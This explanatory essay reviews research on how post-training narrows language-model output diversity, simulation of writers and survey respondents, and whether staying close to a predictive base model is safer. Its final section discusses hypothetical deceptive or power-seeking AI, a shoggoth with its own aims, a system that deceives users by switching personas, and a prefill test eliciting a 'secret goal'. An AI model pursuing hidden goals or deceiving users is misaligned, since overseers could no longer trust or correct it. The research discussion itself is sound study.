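Reinforcement learning did comparatively little damage, even though RL-Zero had no KL penalty to hold it near the base model. The version rewarded for following checkable instructions kept 99%, and the one rewarded on code tasks kept 88%.

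But RL-Zero also gained much less from its training. Its versions solved 50% to 61% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct. In creative writing, a judge had no preference between its stories and the base model's. RL-Zero therefore stayed faithful to the base model partly because training made few of the changes that users would have liked.

Think reasons before it answers, which could also have made its answers more uniform. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty block of reasoning so that the model had to answer at once. They conclude that diversity did not recover on any task and that the collapse therefore lies in the model's weights, not the format of its responses. Their figures support this for most tasks but not for summarisation.

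| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 0.207 |
| Summaries of news articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.072 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 | 0.078 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.093 |
| Creative writing | 0.540 | 0.199 | 0.245 | 0.202 |
| PRISM (contested values) | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 | 0.090 |

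When Think answered without reasoning, its summaries of Reddit posts were almost as varied as the base model's. This variety may be unwanted, since the quality of its news summaries dropped sharply. Accuracy also fell, by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on HumanEval. The developers never trained Think to answer without reasoning, so some of the added variety in its summaries may come from mistakes.

### Errors removed and good answers lost

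Karouzos and colleagues separate the harmless removal of errors from real narrowing by measuring diversity across all responses and across only the correct ones. Suppose diversity falls from 0.30 to 0.10 across all responses and from 0.24 to 0.10 across the correct ones. The drop is 0.20 overall and 0.14 among correct responses, so 70% of the loss (0.14/0.20) counts as narrowing and 30% as the removal of errors.

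The split varied widely between tasks. On IFEval, which tests whether responses obey checkable instructions, narrowing among correct responses accounted for 83% of the drop. It accounted for between 57% and 64% in mathematics, 38% on the programming test MBPP, and under 10% on HumanEval.

A model that starts with little variety can lose a large share of it without losing much. On most of these tasks, the base model's correct answers amounted to only 1.7 effectively distinct responses, compared with between 1.3 and 1.6 for the trained models. The base model had little variety because there aren't many different ways to explain a short calculation.

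Some of the lost variety was nonetheless useful. RL-Zero trained on mathematics and Think without its reasoning each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems. RL-Zero's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and a majority vote over 16 samples improved its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for Think. Different wordings of the same correct answer can't change a vote, so RL-Zero probably gained more because its mistakes were more scattered and therefore less likely to outvote the right answer.

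The gains from post-training were large. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56% in the base model to 93% in Think. The base model could already solve nearly every problem within 16 attempts, so the gain was again in reliability. In news summarisation, the base model beat the reference summaries in 26% to 48% of comparisons, while the post-trained models did so in 83% to 95%. In creative writing, both Think and Instruct won more than 97% of comparisons with the base model.

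Creative writing is also where the trade-off is hardest to judge. The effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A story prompt has no correct answer, so the method for separating errors from narrowing doesn't apply. A language model compared the stories in pairs, and Karouzos and colleagues warn that such judges have limited reliability on creative work. Even a perfect judge of individual stories could not have detected that a model's next fifteen were much the same.

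The method also doesn't show whether the variety lost on questions of value was worth keeping. On these questions, Think lost 78% of the base model's diversity. Its answers on PRISM still contradicted one another more often than they agreed, while Instruct's no longer did. Think may have kept a range of opinions or may merely have been inconsistent, and the measurements can't distinguish the two.

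### Larger models may lose more

Springer and colleagues measured how the variety of stories changes with model size in two families, Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 to 70 billion). They had each model write stories beginning "Once upon a time", labelled features such as the location, genre and main character's name, and calculated the entropy of the labels. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, but the official assistants built on them wrote less varied ones as size increased. They credit an earlier benchmark, NoveltyBench, with first reporting this pattern.

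When an assistant wrote several stories in one conversation and was told to make them different, entropy rose but stayed below the base model's. With this method, larger Qwen models still did worse than smaller ones, but size no longer made much difference in the Llama family.

The proposed explanation is that larger models fit the fine-tuning data more closely. If those data contain a narrow range of stories, the model that fits them best will also write a narrow range. In their own training runs, Springer and colleagues found that a better fit was associated with less variety, and that adding more fine-tuning examples reduced variety further.

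The trend is less regular in the three small models that they trained from scratch. Entropy fell between the base model and the fine-tuned one by 1.38 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.83 at 1 billion and 1.68 at 2.5 billion. Their main purpose was to test a training method that preserves variety, so they also had to show that the loss is avoidable, and they conclude that it is.

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counted only variety among good-quality outputs and found a different result on model size. Larger models generally produced more diverse output than smaller ones, in both code and stories. The two results are compatible, because a larger assistant can write better stories that resemble one another more. Whether its diversity score rises or falls depends on how much the score rewards quality.

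### The case that little of value was lost

The most direct defence of post-training is that one good answer can contain what used to take several answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on two sets of open-ended questions. One set contained 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, and the other contained 50 requests for information or advice from online forums and similar sources.

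On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers shared about twice as many words with one another as the base model's did. They were also longer, averaging 412 words compared with the base model's 37, and GPT-4 rated them more helpful (4.78 out of 5, compared with 2.21).

Lake and colleagues then looked for useful material that the chat model had dropped. For each chat model answer, they drew five answers from the base model and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each one was and how much of it the chat answer covered. Base answers that contained something new were usually unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly repeated what was in the chat answer.

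They also sorted the answers to the controversial questions by position. The base model usually argued either "yes" or "no", and its position changed between samples. Most of the chat model's answers presented both sides, so someone who read only one answer was more likely to see both sides if it came from the chat model.

In a further experiment, Lake and colleagues tried to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers without further training. They gave it example answers to similar questions and a summary of what the chat model had written. Its answers were almost as similar to the chat model's answers as those were to each other. They take this as evidence that post-training selects the useful part of what the base model could already write. But the summary contains much of the content, so the result is stronger evidence of what the base model can express than of what it would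 come up with on its own.

The search for missing material could show that common views survive, but it would also seldom have detected the loss of a rare one. If a view appears in 2% of the base model's answers, five samples will include it for only about one question in ten. The helpfulness rating adds to the problem, because a 37-word answer may score badly for being brief even if it makes a point that the long answer leaves out. Lake and colleagues caution that they tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters on questions in English, and that their analysis does not cover views missing from the base model.

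The second defence concerns usable variety. Shypula and colleagues wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specified the input but left the program's purpose open. They drew 32 programs per task and ran them all. A program was valid if it produced output without errors on every test, and two programs counted as the same if their outputs always matched. One version of their measure divides the number of distinct valid programs by the number drawn.

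Suppose 8 of a base model's 32 programs run, and all 8 do different things. Its score is 8/32, or 0.25. If 28 of a post-trained model's 32 programs run but half of those duplicate others, its score is 14/32, or 0.44. The post-trained model repeats itself more but still produces more distinct working programs.

Shypula and colleagues found that every kind of post-training raised the diversity of usable programs above the base model's, and that reinforcement learning raised it more than SFT alone. Among programs that ran, however, models trained on preferences produced more duplicates than models trained with SFT. They conclude that the increase in quality more than made up for the repetition.

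For stories, they replaced the test runs with ratings from a language model. Each pair of stories scores the product of the two quality ratings and the difference between the stories:

score = quality of first × quality of second × (1 − similarity)

Two base-model stories with a quality of 0.4 and a similarity of 0.3 score 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11. Two post-trained stories with a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.7 score 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.24. The second pair scores about twice as high, although its stories are much more alike. The experiment had roughly this result, with post-training raising the combined score but making the stories more alike.

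The combined score is reasonable for a user who wants a handful of drafts, since a bad draft is no use however original it is. The score is compatible with the finding that stories converge, and someone who cares more about originality could penalize that convergence more heavily.

### One better story for a thousand users

A few dozen samples per prompt show what one person might see. A popular assistant answers similar requests from many people, and the balance between quality and variety can differ at that scale.

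Suppose a post-trained model has 20 good stories for a request and picks among them at random, while a base model writes a good story one time in ten but never repeats one. In 32 responses, the post-trained model produces about 16 different good stories and the base model about 3. In 1,000 responses, the post-trained model has still produced only 20, while the base model has produced about 100.

Each user is better off with the post-trained model, because the base model gives nine people in ten a bad story. But the thousand users together receive a fifth as many different good stories. Comparing single responses can't reveal this loss, and no user has reason to complain, since nobody sees what the others received.

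The Olmo 3 results suggest that two users with the same prompt would get the same plot about 14% of the time from the base model and about 38% of the time from the trained ones. This is a rough estimate because it treats the effective number of stories as a number of equally likely plots.

People could avoid this by using different assistants, if the assistants differed enough. Dhingra reviews work by Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found that repeated samples from one model converge on the same ideas and that models from separate training runs also resemble each other. They call this an "Artificial Hivemind". Shared training material is one possible reason for the similarity between models. Olmo 3 Instruct, for example, learned partly from responses written by OpenAI's models, so it could have acquired some of their habits.

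Real users don't all type the same prompt. They bring their own characters, arguments and experiences, which should make the results more varied than a laboratory test suggests. Studies of co-writing can help show whether post-training still reduces variety in these conditions, because the participants bring their own ideas. Padmakumar and He, whose experiment is described by Dhingra and also by Shypula and colleagues, found that essays people wrote with help from a model trained by RLHF were less diverse than essays they wrote with a base model. The difference between the two models points to post-training and not just to the use of a machine.

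Work on brainstorming is consistent with this but less specific. Anderson and colleagues (2024) found that different people had more similar ideas when they used ChatGPT. As Dhingra presents it, the finding concerns language models as creative aids in general, so we can't tell from it how much of the similarity a base model would have avoided. Moon and colleagues (2025) compared essays by models with essays by people, and found that each additional essay added less that was new, and that this decline was faster for the models' essays.

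How much the lost variety matters depends on how people use the text. A child who enjoys a bedtime story loses nothing if another child hears the same one. But repetition is a problem for a magazine editor who receives 200 submissions with the same plot, or for a research field whose members all ask an assistant for ideas and pursue the same three. For the editor and the field, the value of an idea depends partly on how many other people have it.

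Losing variety also makes people more likely to share the same mistakes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that taking a majority vote over 16 samples made every model less accurate, because the most frequent answer was often the misconception. People whose advisers make different mistakes may notice them by comparing notes, but when thousands of people get the same wrong answer from one model, comparing notes will only confirm it.

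### Covering views and giving them in proportion

Much of the disagreement about lost variety on contested questions is between two ideas of what a pluralistic model should do. Lake and colleagues call them distributional pluralism and Overton pluralism, terms from a 2024 paper by Sorensen and colleagues. Under distributional pluralism, a model expresses different views in different responses to the same question. Under Overton pluralism, each response presents the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the "Overton window", the set of positions that a society treats as acceptable in public debate.

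Suppose 70% of people support a new bypass, 25% oppose it and 5% want a railway instead. A model that matched these proportions would argue for the railway in only 5% of its responses and for the bypass in 70%, so 95% of its users would not learn from it that anyone wants a railway. A model that covered the range would describe all three positions to every user.

For someone who asks one question and reads one reply, a reply that covers the range of views is usually better. A one-sided answer picked at random informs them poorly, even if the proportions of such answers are right across the whole population. On such questions, the fall in diversity between samples that Lake and colleagues measured looks more like variety moving into each reply than variety being lost.

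An answer can cover every view and still misrepresent how common or well supported each one is. Giving one paragraph each to the case for the bypass, the case against it and the case for the railway suggests that the three positions have similar support. The model could state the proportions in words, just as it can answer "Probably" instead of answering "Yes" 80% of the time. But the reader then depends on the model's estimate of those proportions, which training for balanced answers does not improve.

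Some questions also don't warrant a two-sided answer. The controversial questions in the Llama 2 experiment included one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, where it makes little sense to count an answer as more pluralistic because it presents both positions. A more absurd example is text-davinci-002's reply that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real, which allows for every view and gives the user no information.

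A single answer can also cover the range of possibilities only for some kinds of text. An assistant can list ten premises for a story, but it can't write all ten stories as one. The same is true of a poem, a company name or a plan for a research project. If a model gives everyone the same response to these requests, a longer response wouldn't restore the variety, so the defence based on long answers doesn't apply where sameness across users does the most harm.

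A single balanced answer also makes every reader depend on the same selection. If the model leaves out the railway, no reader sees it mentioned, whereas a few might if the answers varied. Some users also want to know the proportions of different views. A survey researcher who draws a thousand responses to learn how opinion on the bypass might divide can't learn that from a thousand copies of the same balanced paragraph.

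## Whether an assistant can still simulate other writers

A researcher who wants a thousand realistic answers to a survey question needs a model that can write as a thousand different people. Base models can do something like this, but post-training concentrates on a single character, the Assistant, and it isn't clear how much of the base model's range remains.

### A model of many writers

janus's essay *Simulators* (2022) popularised the view of base models as simulators. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus compares a prompt to a window onto possible worlds. The prompt settles some facts and leaves others open, and each sample fills them in differently. A letter that begins "I'm sorry to write with bad news" could come from a landlord, a bank or a sister. Once a sample mentions Dad's funeral, the landlord and the bank become unlikely, and the rest of the letter has to sound like the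 sister.

In an idealised form, the model's probabilities are a weighted average over possible writers w:

p(text | prompt) = Σ p(w | prompt) × p(text | w, prompt)

The probability of a continuation depends on how likely each writer is, given the prompt, and how likely that writer is to continue with that text. Post-training could damage either one. If it only makes other writers less likely, a clearer prompt can make them likely again. Suppose the odds favour the Assistant over a sailor by 1,000 to 1, and the sailor is ten times as likely as the Assistant to write each sentence of a diary in the prompt. After three sentences the odds are even, and after six they favour the sailor by 1,000 to 1. But if post-training has changed how the model writes as a sailor, a longer diary may not help.

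Fiction depends mainly on the second factor. Marks and colleagues describe a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue it, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Forecasting behaviour also requires a model to predict choices an assistant would advise against. Simulating a survey depends on both factors, because a model that writes convincing opponents of a policy will still give the wrong result if it writes too few of them.

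### Predicting documents and planning answers

A direct test is to measure how well a model predicts documents that other people wrote. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compares the Llama 2 and OLMo base models with assistants built on them, which it groups as RLHF models. Across nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers and news, the assistants consistently had higher perplexity than their base models, meaning they predicted the text less well. This was true even of conversations with assistants, which post-training prepares a model to write.

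They then trained all the models further on each collection. The assistants still predicted the text less well than base models given the same extra training, so their loss of ability was more than a surface habit. But the experiment covered only a few models from 2023 and 2024 and did not repeat runs with different random seeds, and longer training might have closed the gap.

When the assistants continued text they had generated themselves, their most probable next token had an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, the assistants spread their probability over slightly more tokens than the base models did.

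Li and colleagues also drew 100 responses to each of 80 prompts. They sampled the base models more conservatively, so that both kinds of model produced a similar variety of phrases overall. The assistants still reused long phrases much more often. On average, the most common ten-word phrase appeared in 60% of an assistant's responses to a prompt. Li and colleagues call phrases that recur at the same point in many responses anchor spans. Most responses contain the same anchor spans in the same order, though the wording between them varies.

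"Predicting vs. Acting: A Trade-off Between World Modeling & Agent Modeling" proposes that anchor spans, phrases that recur across a model's answers to the same prompt, help the model plan. An early paragraph can prepare for a later one only if the model can roughly predict what the later one will contain. Returning to familiar phrases keeps the text predictable and reduces the risk that one odd word will derail it. To predict other people's documents, however, the model has to leave some probability for every turn the text might take. On this account, concentrating probability on anchor spans makes long answers coherent but also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

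The models' internal activity provides some evidence for planning. Simple predictors trained on that activity guessed the Llama 2 assistant's next few tokens more accurately than they guessed the base model's. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant's text is easier to predict in any case.

"Predicting vs. Acting" also suggests that some conflict between acting and predicting is unavoidable in a model of fixed capacity. This is less convincing, because a model could write predictably in the Assistant's turns and spread its probabilities more widely elsewhere. The paper also suggests a system that switches between a predicting model and an acting model, which would avoid the conflict entirely.

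A later experiment partly supports their finding. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) measured how well models predict what users write to assistants. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant did worse than a 1-billion-parameter model. After further training to write as users, the model built from the 8-billion-parameter assistant had a worse perplexity (27.25) than one built from a 1-billion-parameter assistant (18.45). Larger models normally predict text better, so something in the larger assistant's training seems to have made its predictions worse. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two assistants also differ in size.

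### Different authors and different people

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) examines whether a model can still sound like different people, which perplexity doesn't show. It looks at the implied author, the personality that readers infer from a story's vocabulary and style. It analyses 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and finds that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to take on different perspectives. It attributes this to overfitting during alignment. But successive commercial models can differ in other parts of their training too, which was also a problem for the early comparisons between davinci and text-davinci-002.

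Varied answers also don't prove that a model is simulating varied people. Suppose a researcher surveys everyone in two towns twice, asking which colour they associate with a word. In the first town, half the people say red both times and the other half say blue both times. In the second, everyone picks red or blue at random each time. The totals are about the same, but only the first town contains people with different associations.

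Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tell these cases apart by measuring how much one simulated person's two answers differ and how much answers differ between people. In the second town, the two amounts are equal. The researchers asked ten models, each with 7 billion parameters, to match colours to 199 words. Each model answered as 150 simulated people, described in the prompts by race, gender, home town, age and occupation. Other runs used a higher temperature or irrelevant text instead of a description. In a second task, the models chose which of two animals or politicians was more like a third.

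Murthy and colleagues found that no model came close to human diversity, and that models trained on preferences were generally less diverse than the models they were paired with. In four of the five pairs, however, the comparison model had already been instruction-tuned. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what preference training adds to earlier fine-tuning than of how far an assistant is from its base model.

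Training a model specifically to play personas may not help. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that supervised training of this kind narrowed the simulated population without making individual personas more accurate, and that reinforcement learning further reduced how much of the human range the population covered. The paper calls alignment a plausible but unproven contributor to this narrowing.

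### Predictions outside the Assistant's turns

Marks and colleagues used a coin-flip experiment to test whether the Assistant's preferences affect what the model writes as someone else. In each prompt, a user describes two tasks, says a coin flip will decide between them, and stops just before giving the result. In one example, heads meant calculating the chance of rolling seven with two dice, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

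One experiment paired each of five tasks that the model preferred with each of five that it avoided, and tried each pair both ways round, for 50 prompts. The post-trained model gave a much higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. Its base model usually gave each result a probability of about 50%.

This matters because the missing word is in the user's text, while post-training teaches the model what to write for the Assistant, and the Assistant's preferences have no bearing on how a coin lands. If the same bias affected predictions about elections or negotiations, a forecast could favour outcomes the Assistant prefers even when nobody had asked for its opinion. The experiment used only coin flips and tasks the model strongly preferred or avoided, so it can't show how large such a bias would be. Marks and colleagues suggest "persona leakage" as one explanation, in which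 the Assistant's traits become more likely in everything the model writes.

In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 received the beginning of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, without any chat formatting, and always changed the subject. This change in the model's behavior outside the Assistant's turns is useful, although it makes the model worse at predicting such documents.

In most cases, though, they find that post-trained models continue text outside the chat format much as base models do. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it continued with the code that would surround those words in a notebook file instead of writing a poem. Something similar can happen even inside a chat. When a user's whole message was a placeholder from a programming template, Claude Opus 4.5 continued with a Python script.

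These observations are compatible with the coin-flip result. "It came up heads" is a natural continuation, so a single sample would look normal, and the bias appears only in the probabilities. The resemblance to base models is also an informal impression, and the poem example comes from a different model. Post-trained models may therefore write convincing documents outside the chat format but get the proportions of different outcomes wrong, which would be tolerable when writing fiction but not when simulating poll responses.

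### Playing respondents and estimating a poll

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using a model to simulate a survey. In emulation, the model answers many times as an individual, and the researcher counts the answers. In estimation, the model states what percentage of people would choose each option. They tested three base models and the assistants built on them with 59 questions from a 2019 American survey on economic issues. The models answered for the public as a whole and for six groups, such as Democrats and Protestants.

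Their main measure of error, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated shares. If 40, 30, 20 and 10% of people choose each of four answers and a model simulates 70, 20, 10 and 0%, the differences add up to 60 points and the error is half that, or 0.30. The table shows average errors.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, assistant | Estimation, base | Estimation, assistant |
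|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Base models were clearly better than assistants at emulation, even though the assistants ran at a temperature of 1.5 to increase variety. But the base models weren't very accurate. Giving every option an equal share would have given an error of 0.271, and the base models beat this in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On a second measure, which penalises answers less the closer they are to the right one on the scale, they beat equal shares in 20 of 21.

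The lowest errors came from assistants that estimated the percentages. Claude Opus 4.6, which Grief-Albert and colleagues tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142. Someone who needs only the percentages is therefore better off asking a good assistant. Base models are more useful for generating individual answers.

Emulation also distorted the differences between groups. Base models shrank them to about 70% of their real size, and assistants roughly doubled them. An assistant playing a conservative tends to produce a stereotype, while a base model makes conservatives and liberals too similar. The base models also reproduced more accurately which groups were close to each other and which were far apart.

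These results cover only economic opinions, and between 13% and 21% of the base models' answers were unusable. The prompts also differed, since the base models continued an interview transcript while the assistants followed an instruction to play a survey participant. The assistants might have done better with the transcript prompt.

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. A score of 100 means a perfect match with people's answers, and zero means no better than assuming that each answer gets an equal share. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant scored 27.6, compared with 13.3 for its base model. Assistants with more than 10 billion parameters generally beat their base models, but smaller ones often did worse. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant scored −21.4.

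Post-training added up to 40 points on questions where most people gave the same answer, but the gain shrank steadily as opinion became more divided. It disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of roughly 76 to 24 on a two-option question. The base models did better on questions more evenly divided than that.

Hu and colleagues took the base models' answers from their token probabilities but asked the assistants to state percentages, because assistants do better that way. Large assistants' overall advantage is therefore partly an advantage in estimating percentages. Their losses on divided questions are more surprising. An assistant can write "51% and 49%" without producing varied samples, so its estimates must have been wrong too. According to a statistical analysis of the results, the losses were partly due to answers that were too concentrated.

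Even the five best assistants did very badly on questions about manipulative traits and belief in conspiracy theories, often worse than if they had predicted equal shares for every answer. Post-training discourages assistants from expressing such views, which may explain the failure. But the assistants also had difficulty with tasks unrelated to objectionable views, such as rating jokes.

### Predicting what people do

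Predicting people's choices is a harder test than predicting their opinions, because people often don't act as they or anyone else would recommend. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with assistants from the same developers. For each decision in a game, they recorded the probability each model gave to a choice, such as accepting an offer, and measured how well these probabilities correlated with what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison. The researchers left out pairs in which neither model predicted well or either gave too little probability to the available choices.

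| Task | Base model better | Assistant better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated games of cooperation and coordination | 81 | 13 |
| One-round games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won by a wide margin when people played several rounds, while assistants won on one-round games and lotteries. The same pattern appeared within the longer games. In the first round of bargaining, assistants won 61 comparisons and base models won 32, but from the second round on, base models won 82 and assistants won 4.

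Shapira and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' bias towards how people are supposed to behave. In one-round games, people's choices correlated fairly well (0.62) with the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The assistants' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models' were, so the bias helped. Over several rounds, people remember insults and return favours. Someone might reject a reasonable offer because the previous one was an insult, and an assistant biased towards reasonable behaviour will predict the wrong choice.

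Qwen models account for 97 of the 235 comparisons in the repeated games, so the pairs aren't independent, but base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families. In bargaining, base models' median advantage in correlation was 0.22 among models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 among those with at least 14 billion. Later rounds have longer prompts, however, so the assistants might struggle partly with long histories rather than with predicting vengeful or grateful people.

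### Lost ability or harder access

The assistants succeed at predicting people in one-round games, so they have not lost that ability in general. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge survives and that alignment changes which behaviour the model expresses. Their evidence does not establish that the knowledge survives, because a model could keep its knowledge of textbook games and lose some of what it knew about retaliation.

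Their tests with other prompts suggest that this ability is at least hard to elicit. When base models and assistants received the same plain text with no chat formatting, the base models still predicted people better in five comparisons for every one they lost. Asking the models to predict what a human would do, or to act selfishly or emotionally, didn't close the gap either.

Examples in the prompt can restore some variety. text-davinci-002 kept describing the shapes of letters with the same few rectangles and lines. When janus gave it several examples that each described a letter in a different way, its descriptions became fairly accurate. This suggests that the model could still produce the better descriptions but had become less likely to. But Sorensen and colleagues found with survey answers that examples don't always restore the original flexibility.

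A novelist can work around much of this loss by supplying pages in the right voice, choosing among drafts and editing the result. If an assistant would refuse to describe what a character does, the base model may be the only practical choice. Someone forecasting a negotiation can't find the errors just by reading the output, because a prediction that people will be reasonable looks plausible until the talks fail.

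Developers can also train a model specifically to simulate users. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares assistants trained by talking to different simulated users. A larger simulator produced a better assistant when the simulator had been trained on real users' messages, but not when it was an ordinary language model playing the user.

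A small sample of real answers may be enough to correct a model that simulates survey responses. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey on COVID-19 misinformation. The aim was to match the overall distribution of answers, individual people's answers, and the relationships between answers and personal characteristics. Fine-tuning on the pilot sample gave more balanced results across these aims than would be expected from prompting alone, but accuracy varied between parts of the population. A researcher would still need real answers from each group to find out where the simulation fails.

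## Whether staying close to a predictive model is safer

Some alignment researchers think a post-trained model is safer if it stays close to its base model. In their view, a system that only predicts text has no goals of its own to pursue at people's expense, and an assistant keeps more of that harmlessness the less post-training changes it.

### A predictor and its conditions

The argument for staying close to a predictive model starts from the claim that being good at predicting what a burglar would write does not make a model a burglar. Light post-training then narrows the model's predictions to those that fit a helpful character. If so, the assistant's behaviour should stay within the range of people and characters the model has learned to imitate, and developers can anticipate it.

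*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) develops much of this argument. It compares pretraining to training a system to predict what a set of cameras will show. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events in the world into internet text and then into training data. Prompting the model amounts to asking what else the camera would show, given that it has shown the prompt. The paper treats fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as another way to condition the model's predictions, in line with the Bayesian reading of that penalty.

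"Conditioning Predictive Models" (Hubinger et al., 2023) argues that conditioning a predictive model is the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models. Prediction is a simple objective, so the paper argues that a model trained on it is more likely to really aim at its training objective than a model trained on something else. But the paper acknowledges that a language model could also turn out to be a loose collection of heuristics or a deceptive agent seeking power. The predictor it hopes for would make each prediction as accurate as possible and never shape an early output to make later ones easier to predict.

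Even a perfect predictor can be dangerous, depending on what it predicts. Hubinger and colleagues worry especially that a model might predict the output of another AI system without its users realising. Suppose a researcher gives a model the title page of a brilliant proof dated 2040. If the model assigns a 70% probability to an AI having written it, and a 10% probability to such an AI being malicious, then 7% of its continuations will predict what a malicious AI would write, and these could do harm even though the model itself has no bad aims.

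Prompts and training examples also constrain only what can be observed. In an example that Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work, a camera shows a diamond still in its vault, but a thief may have put a screen in front of the lens. Similarly, a developer can ask for text that reads like honest advice but can't directly require the advice to be honest.

Hubinger and colleagues are uncertain whether a model is still best understood as a predictor after RLHF. The safety argument depends on this, because an assistant that no longer works like a predictor may not be harmless in the way a predictor is.

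### The Assistant as one character among many

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues proposed a more specific account of post-training, the persona selection model. On this account, post-training picks out one of the characters, or personas, that the network learned to simulate in pretraining and refines it into the Assistant. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the idea, describes the base model's version of the Assistant as pure roleplay and claims that this basic picture remains true after post-training. If the account is right, training on a response should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it.

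Some of the evidence is behaviour that developers had no apparent reason to train. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in stories. Both responses make sense if the network models the Assistant on human writers and fictional machines.

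Other evidence comes from the network's internal activity. A persona vector is a direction in that activity that corresponds to a trait, such as a tendency to flatter, and adding the vector strengthens the trait. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found such vectors within the first 0.22% of Olmo 3's pretraining, and they remained largely effective for steering the post-trained model. Post-training suppressed the traits, mostly at the DPO stage, but didn't erase the directions. The study covered only four traits. Marks and colleagues also cite Lu and colleagues, who found that an axis separating the Assistant from other characters already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people.

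These results are good evidence that the assistant still uses the base model's representations of character, but they don't rule out that something else also steers it. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulation engine, and any goals in its output belong to the characters it simulates. On the "shoggoth" view, the network is like an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has its own aims, which could override the character's.

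On an intermediate view, post-training adds a simple mechanism that switches between characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who knows and lies, or it could learn to switch, whenever the Olympics come up, from a well-informed character to one whose knowledge ends in 2020. In the second case no character lies, but the system as a whole still deceives the user.

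If the operating system view is right, developers can make a system safe mainly by making the Assistant a good character, but if the shoggoth view is right, the system could still be unsafe after they do that. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their account is and that the available observations don't settle the matter. However, apart from some rarer cases, post-trained models show no more sign of coherent goals outside chats than base models do, which Marks and colleagues count as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view.

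They expect larger-scale post-training to make models less similar to their base models and to create more opportunities for goals that belong to no persona. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and it seemed to them that the persona account predicted behaviour no worse as a result. But they think the account could plausibly become much less useful in future.

### How far fine-tuning is conditioning

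The strictest version of this account treats fine-tuning as probabilistic conditioning. The base model assigns weights to many hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example raises the weight of those that predicted it and lowers the weight of the rest. This is a stronger claim than that the Assistant resembles a familiar character, because conditioning only reweights hypotheses the base model already contains. It can't add abilities, and it shouldn't change predictions about matters on which the examples give no evidence.

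Some experiments fit this well. Marks and colleagues describe one in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so, but the model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. It had evidently learned how to play the character from a description. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, as one would expect if post-training mostly draws on existing abilities.

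Other results count against the strict view. Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned small models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. Researchers have also found internal features that exist only in post-trained models, though in one study these features made up less than 1% of the total. Many of them relate to refusals or to the chat format. In the coin-flip experiment, the Assistant's preferences changed how the model predicted a coin toss would land in the user's turn.

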